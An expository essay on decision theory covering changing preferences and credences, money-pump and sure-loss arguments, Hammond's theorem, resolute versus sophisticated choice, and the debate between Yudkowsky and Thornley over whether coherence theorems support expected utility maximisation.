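Her present self would go on tour, but teaching has the higher average utility. She doesn't need to keep one utility function throughout her life, as long as she takes account of the several she will have each time she chooses. The calculation is harder if the jobs would change her in different ways, because her choice then also determines which future self she has to include.

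The average also depends on how we scale her utilities at each time. The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so we could divide all her later utilities by ten without changing what her later self prefers. Touring would then average 5.2 and teaching 3.5, so she would go on tour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about two people with identical preferences over holidays, one of whom might love the best holiday while the other finds it only the least bad. To average the musician's utilities, we need to know how much teaching will matter to her in ten years compared with how much touring matters to her now, and we can't learn that from her preferences among gambles at either time.

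## What exploitation and planning arguments show about changing numbers

The musician's changing values may lead to regret, but they don't guarantee that she loses money. An agent with changing credences can lose money whatever happens. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, and the agent's utility is linear in money. In one problem the agent uses a credence in rain of 0.6 and buys the ticket for $58. In another it uses 0.4 and sells an identical ticket for $42. As with the walker's tickets on rain, the payoffs cancel, and the agent loses $16 whether or not it rains.

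Buying at $58 and selling at $42 proves that the agent used different credences, because the purchase makes sense only with a credence of at least 0.58 and the sale only with a credence of at most 0.42. It is harder to say whether the loss proves the agent was irrational.

### When a sure loss is a fault

Some sure losses are innocent. Suppose the agent buys the ticket at breakfast with a credence of 0.6, and expects the sky at noon to move that credence either up to 0.8 or down to 0.4, with equal probability. The sky clears, and the agent sells for $42. It has now lost $16 for certain, but it had a good reason for each trade, and at breakfast the loss was only a possibility. A bookie who knew no more about the weather could not have counted on the profit. So the two trades are evidence of a fault only if the agent learned nothing relevant in between. (The Lewis–Teller argument for conditionalization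 does allow for learning, but the bookie has to know in advance how the agent will respond to it.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, points out in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that someone who offers to trade with you may know something you don't. If they want to sell you a ticket on rain, you should think rain less likely, and if they want to buy one, more likely. A cautious trader might therefore pay at most $40 for the ticket and sell it for no less than $60. Nobody can make a certain profit from this trader, because the buying price is below the selling price. Our agent also has two prices, but it will pay more for the ticket than it will sell it for.

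The philosopher Alan Hájek has observed that inconsistent prices can also produce guaranteed gains. A friendly bookie could sell our agent a ticket for $38 when its credence is 0.4 and buy one for $62 when its credence is 0.6, leaving the agent $24 richer whatever the weather. But an agent with a steady credence of 0.5 would also accept both trades, and would refuse the two that lost $16.

The bookie also relies on the agent to value each bet separately. Together, the two losing trades cost $16 and pay nothing in any weather, so the agent would refuse them if offered both as a package. Separate valuation is harmless for someone with a steady credence and linear utility, because the value of several bets is then the sum of their individual values. In general it is a poor policy, because the value of one bet can depend on which others the agent holds.

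Suppose instead that the bookie offers the trades one at a time, and that the agent considers its total holdings each time. It starts with no bets, buys the ticket for $58, and then sells it for $42. To accept both trades, it must prefer holding the ticket, bought for $58, to its starting position, and prefer a certain loss of $16 to that holding. It also prefers its starting position to a certain loss of $16. If all three preferences belong to one ranking, they are circular. If the ranking changed between the trades, each ranking may be consistent, but the agent still loses $16.

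Foresight would help even an agent that can't keep its credence stable. If the agent knows it will later sell the ticket for $42, it has no reason to pay $58 for it now.

This kind of waste can happen without a bookie. In an example from Arbital, Robert runs a hospital and cares only about saving as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Suppose he turns down a dialysis machine that costs $100,000 and would save three lives, but spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one. In the first decision he acts as if a life were worth less than about $33,333, and in the second as if it were worth at least $1,000,000. He could have bought the machine instead of the transplant, saved two more lives and kept $900,000.

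This is a good reason for Robert to use one price in both decisions, but it depends on the decisions sharing a budget and an aim. If he can't carry money over from one year to the next, using a different price next year doesn't necessarily waste any lives.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond gave a more general argument for consistency in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). He derived von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom from requirements on how agents plan, rather than describing a particular series of trades. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong essay that rejects the axiom, states the theorem using dynamic consistency (carrying out the plan one preferred at the start) and consequentialism (choosing based only on what is still possible), the same two requirements that led to conditionalization.

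Suppose an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B when it can have only one of the two. We now put this choice into a larger problem, in which the agent has a chance *p* of getting to choose between A and B, and otherwise receives C. If it gets to choose, only A and B are still possible, so by consequentialism it takes A, whatever C was. By dynamic consistency, it must also have preferred the plan of taking A at the start. If it values a plan in the same way as the lottery that the plan produces, then

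$$A \succ B \;\Rightarrow\; pA+(1-p)C \;\succ\; pB+(1-p)C$$

where the symbol ≻ means "is preferred to". Since *p* can be any positive chance and C any lottery, this is Independence for strict preferences.

Yudkowsky illustrates what can happen to an agent that violates it. A switch has two positions, A and B, and starts at A. In a minute, someone will toss a fair coin. The agent gets the prize for the switch's position if the coin lands tails, and nothing if it lands heads.

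| | Switch at A | Switch at B |
|---|---|---|
| Prospects before the toss | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |
| Prospects after tails | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |

Many people prefer B in the first row and A in the second. As with Allais's bets, no single utility function fits both preferences. The first requires winning $5 million to be worth more than 10/9 times as much as winning $1 million, and the second requires it to be worth less. Someone with both preferences will pay a penny to move the switch to B before the toss. If the coin lands tails, they will pay another penny to move it back. They would have done better to leave the switch alone.

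Yudkowsky advises asking whether the extra $4 million would improve your life at least a ninth as much as the first million. If so, you should choose B both times, and if not, A both times.

Hammond's version of consequentialism concerns whole decision trees. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), by the philosopher Edward McClennen, explains that it makes the structure of a tree irrelevant to the consequences an agent should accept, so two trees with the same possible consequences must lead to the same choices. This is already a strong assumption of stability. An agent that ranks A above B in one problem and B above A in the next, with the same options and no new information, violates it even when no lotteries are involved. The theorem therefore assumes stable preferences without explaining why preferences should be stable. It shows what stable preferences over lotteries must be like if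 agents also follow through on their plans.

Hammond regards his 2022 article *Prerationality as avoiding predictably regrettable consequences* as an advance on the earlier paper. In it, he asks when a family of preference relations is "prerational". Each relation must be complete and transitive and satisfy Independence, and the family as a whole must satisfy a strict form of the sure-thing principle, which links the relations to each other. With some further assumptions, he obtains a form of expected utility in which no event has a probability of zero. This is natural given a strict sure-thing principle, because improving an act's outcome in an event of probability zero would not improve the act's expected utility.

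### Resolute choice

Hammond's theorem allows people to violate Independence without being exploited if they keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. McClennen called this *resolute choice*. A resolute agent chooses the best plan for the whole decision tree at the start and then carries it out. It pays a penny to move the switch to B, and if the coin lands tails, it leaves the switch there rather than paying a second penny.

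After tails, however, the agent turns down a guaranteed million that it would choose if offered the same two options on their own. If rationality consists in acting on one's present preferences, that looks like a mistake. McClennen suggested that a resolute agent adjusts its preferences within the tree, so that after tails it prefers to keep B. This removes the conflict by making the agent's preference between two options depend on how it came to face them. The agent then avoids exploitation because its preferences change to fit its plan.

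*Why you must maximize expected utility*, another LessWrong essay, objects to this dependence on the past. It considers whether someone could break an axiom only when nobody can exploit them. Suppose you want to save as many lives as possible and must choose between two plans at 12:01. The essay argues that it would be strange for the better plan to depend on whether you also had a choice at 11:59. If you consistently want to steer the future in one direction, only the future should matter.

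The objection is persuasive for someone who cares only about lives saved, but people sometimes care about how a result came about. In the essay's example, a parent has two children and one old car to give away. The parent is indifferent between giving it to the older child and the younger, but prefers tossing a coin to either. This violates Independence. A parent who looked only at what was still possible would also want to toss again after the coin had landed, and so would never give the car away. A resolute parent tosses once and gives the car to the child who wins.

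The essay's own solution is to treat "the older child got the car after a coin toss" as a separate outcome from "I chose the older child". The parent can then maximise expected utility, but we again need some limit on which differences make outcomes separate.

*On The Independence Axiom* gives ergodicity economics as an example of resolute choice. In ergodicity economics, an agent switches from linear to logarithmic utility when gains compound. According to the essay, nobody can exploit this switch, because the agent evaluates its entire future at the start.

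This depends on what the agent foresees. Suppose it has 1,000 kroner and thinks that its gains will always add up. It pays 40 kroner for an even chance of gaining 500 or losing 400, which is worth 50 on average. Before playing the gamble, it switches to logarithmic utility. The gamble would now leave it with 1,460 or 560, which by that function is worth about 904 for certain, so it pays another 40 to get rid of the gamble and keeps 920. If the agent had known all along that its gains would later multiply, planning for its entire future should have stopped it from buying the gamble. If it has only just found out, it may have lost the 80 kroner as innocently as the agent whose sky cleared. But if it changed utility functions for no reason, it wasted the money.

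### Sophisticated choice

*Sophisticated choice* is another name for Strotz's consistent planning, in which an agent chooses the best plan that it will actually carry out. In Yudkowsky's example, a sophisticated agent knows it would move the switch back after tails, so paying to move it to B would achieve nothing. It leaves the switch at A and keeps both pennies.

The agent hasn't got what it wanted, though, since it prefers B before the toss. Suppose someone offers to lock the switch at B for $10. The agent accepts, because otherwise it would end up with A. But it could have had B for a penny by moving the switch and leaving it there. Thoma uses a similar case to show that sophisticated agents can choose a course of action that leaves them worse off in every state than another they could have taken. (Rubinstein's agent, which might pay to lose its last chance to decline a bet, has the same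 problem.)

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld replied that the cheaper course isn't really available to such an agent, because the agent knows it would not follow through. Thoma answers that nothing outside the agent prevents it from following through. The course is unavailable only because the agent insists on sophisticated choice, the strategy that Seidenfeld has to defend.

A sophisticated agent may also pay to stay ignorant. If it had to set the switch permanently without seeing the coin, it would choose B. It might therefore pay someone to hide the result until the agent can no longer move the switch, even though free information should never be harmful.

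Cyclical preferences cause more trouble. Thoma gives the example of a tenant who compares three apartments, A, B and C, in three respects.

| Respect | Best | Second best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | C | B | A |
| View | B | A | C |
| Journey to work | A | C | B |

B beats A in two respects, C beats B in two, and A beats C in two. A tenant who goes by the majority of respects prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, even if returning to A costs $25. The tenant starts with A, and the rental agency offers a swap to B, then to C, then back to A for the $25 fee.

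If the offers stop as soon as the tenant refuses one, foresight is enough to avoid the fee. The tenant knows that moving to C would lead to paying it. Since B is better than A with a $25 fee, the tenant moves to B and stays there.

Wlodek Rabinowicz found a version in which foresight doesn't protect the tenant. The agency makes three offers and repeats any offer that the tenant refuses. The tenant will accept the third offer, whatever it is. So in the second round, a tenant who still has A will end up with B by refusing or C by accepting, and accepts because they prefer C to B. A tenant who has B will end up with C by refusing or with A and the $25 fee by accepting, and accepts because they prefer A to C even with the fee. In the first round, therefore, refusing leads to C and accepting leads back to A with the fee. The tenant accepts all three offers and pays $25 to stay in the same apartment.

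Rabinowicz's case shows that sophisticated agents with cyclical preferences can be money-pumped, so *On The Independence Axiom* is wrong to claim that sophisticated agents are immune. Even an agent with an ordinary ranking may pay $10 for a lock it doesn't need.

Some alternatives to expected utility handle planning better than others. *Dynamic Choice and Nonexpected Utility* (1998) studies agents who work backwards from their last choice and use the same type of theory at every stage. It finds that *multiple priors* models can meet these conditions in a given decision tree much as expected utility does. In these models, an agent has several probability functions and typically values an act by its lowest expected utility among them. An agent can therefore plan consistently without having a single probability function. Rank-dependent agents, by contrast, can depart from expected utility in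 at most one stage of the tree.

### Thoma's argument about stable dispositions

Most decision theorists judge an agent's choices by its preferences over complete outcomes. Thoma argues that this standard can't explain what the tenant did wrong. The tenant prefers A with the fee to C, and for each apartment there is another it likes better. We think the tenant did badly because it wants money and gave some up for nothing. Thoma therefore judges choices by more basic desires, such as those for money, space and a short commute. In her view, it is irrational to end up with less of something you want and no more of anything else you want, if you could have avoided this by making choices that your desires supported at each point.

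These desires often conflict, and there may be several reasonable ways to weigh them. A tenant could rank C above B above A, or A above C above B, without misrepresenting what it wants. But switching between these rankings is enough to cause a loss, even though neither contains a cycle. If the tenant uses the first ranking while moving from A to B and then to C, and the second when the agency offers A for $25, it pays $25 to return to where it started.

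A stable ranking without cycles would prevent this. But the tenant can also keep its cyclical preferences and refuse one trade at the right moment, or temporarily prefer to stay where it is. Neither response wastes money. Thoma concludes that instrumental rationality, or taking good means to one's ends, doesn't require stable preferences without cycles unless the agent also wants its dispositions to choose to be stable. Such an agent has a reason to prefer the stable ranking, because the other responses frustrate that desire unnecessarily.

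She reaches the same conclusion about Independence. The agent with the switch can avoid waste by being resolute, so it needs preferences that always satisfy the axiom only if it wants stable dispositions. A similar desire would give people a reason not to let their choice between two options depend on other options they reject. She doesn't find such desires strange, since people may want to be settled about how they weigh one thing against another. But she doesn't think instrumental rationality can require anyone to have them.

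One objection is that people don't know which offers they will receive and may forget the ones they have turned down. A tenant who plans to refuse a trade at the right moment may not recognise that moment. Thoma accepts that this favours a stable ranking in practice, but points out that the objection doesn't apply if the tenant knows every offer in advance. She also thinks stability can be too restrictive. In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the *self-torturer*, a person receives money each time they turn up a device that causes pain, and each increase in pain is too small to feel. They would be wise to stop somewhere, perhaps at setting 300. But if someone later offers them a single choice between 300 and 301, they may have no good reason to refuse the extra money.

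Her answer about forgetting works less well in problems that involve uncertainty. In ordinary life, we don't get a list of future offers. An agent that makes many trades would need to remember all of them to avoid waste, whereas one with stable credences and utilities can consider each trade as it comes. So even an agent that wants only money has a reason to keep its credences and utilities stable. How strong that reason is depends on how much the agent stands to lose and how good its memory is, so it doesn't make stability a general requirement.

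Thoma's argument also seems stronger for attitudes to risk than for credences. She imagines someone who wants only muffins and must choose between 40 muffins for certain and an even chance of 100 or none. Either choice seems a reasonable way to pursue muffins. But if this person trades the 40 muffins for the gamble on Monday, then trades the gamble for 39 muffins on Tuesday, they end up with one muffin fewer than they started with. They can avoid this by remembering Monday's trade, without having to keep the same attitude to risk for life.

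The agent with two credences in rain could avoid its sure loss in the same way. But remembering its trades would not make both credences accurate, or explain why the same evidence supports 0.6 in one problem and 0.4 in the other. These objections don't depend on a desire for stable dispositions. Thoma's conclusion is about what an agent's ends require, and there may be separate reasons for keeping one's beliefs consistent.

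### The debate over coherence theorems

Yudkowsky is much less permissive than Thoma. He claims that a large family of *coherence theorems* all support probabilities and utility functions. In each case, if an agent isn't defeating its own purposes in some particular way, we can describe it as having a corresponding kind of consistency. In one of his examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends up with five apples and one orange, having lost three apples for nothing. No consistent rate of exchange between apples and oranges could justify all her trades.

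He applies this to advanced AI. A powerful machine might still waste resources because perfect consistency takes too much computation. But if humans cannot see the waste, he argues, the machine will appear to them to have consistent preferences. He proposes expected utility as a default way of thinking about such systems.

Yudkowsky admits that his examples are not proofs, but "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He believes the real argument is the statistician Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem*. In a simple version, there are finitely many possible worlds, and an agent chooses a policy specifying what to do after each observation. The agent may choose between policies at random. The theorem says that a policy is undominated (no other does at least as well in every world and better in at least one) exactly when it maximises expected utility for some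 probability function that gives every world a positive probability.

In the rain example, buying a ticket at $58 and selling it at $42 loses $16 whether or not it rains, so doing nothing dominates it. Buying the ticket and keeping it gains $42 if it rains and loses $58 otherwise. Doing nothing doesn't dominate that, and the purchase is consistent with any credence in rain of at least 0.58. But the theorem assumes the utility of each result, so it can't show that an agent must have a utility function.

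In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that, contrary to what Yudkowsky and others had claimed, no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy. The theorems people cite need further assumptions, above all Completeness. Agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility.

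The cautious trader who buys at $40 and sells at $60 may have such a gap. Suppose this trader has no preference between the ticket and any sum from $40 to $60, but isn't indifferent either, since adding a dollar to the sum doesn't create a preference. The trader might then choose either one, and so might buy the ticket for $58 and sell it for $42. Thornley suggests preventing this with a rule against choosing anything you consider worse than an option you turned down earlier. A trader who follows the rule and has bought the ticket for $58 will not sell it for $42, because that is worse than keeping the $58.

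Someone who watched this trader buy the ticket and keep it could describe the trader's credence as 0.6. But if the first offer had been to sell a ticket for $42, the trader might have accepted, and would then have seemed to have a credence of 0.4. The rule keeps the trader's choices consistent within one series of trades, but it doesn't guarantee the same credence in every series.

One commenter on Thornley's essay accepted his mathematics but disagreed that people had made a serious error. The commenter argued that any English summary of a theorem leaves out some assumptions, because mathematicians often build them into definitions, and that a good summary mentions those its readers might reject. Thornley answered that this case was easy to summarise. If people meant the complete class theorem, they could have said that an agent with complete and transitive preferences that avoids dominated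 strategies must be representable as maximising expected utility. He added that the money-pump argument for Transitivity also seems to need Completeness, so anyone who doubts one has reason to doubt the other.

The commenter conceded the point about Transitivity but thought it did not change the conclusion. For people who work on AI, the commenter would rather emphasise the assumption that an AI system has preferences or goals at all.

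The commenter gave a toy theorem to show what a definition can hide. The theorem assumed both Completeness and that preferences don't depend on time. The second assumption is easy to overlook because theorists usually write down one preference relation without a date. Without it, the agent that pays $58 for a ticket and later sells it for $42 can have complete and transitive preferences on both occasions, and maximise expected utility each time.
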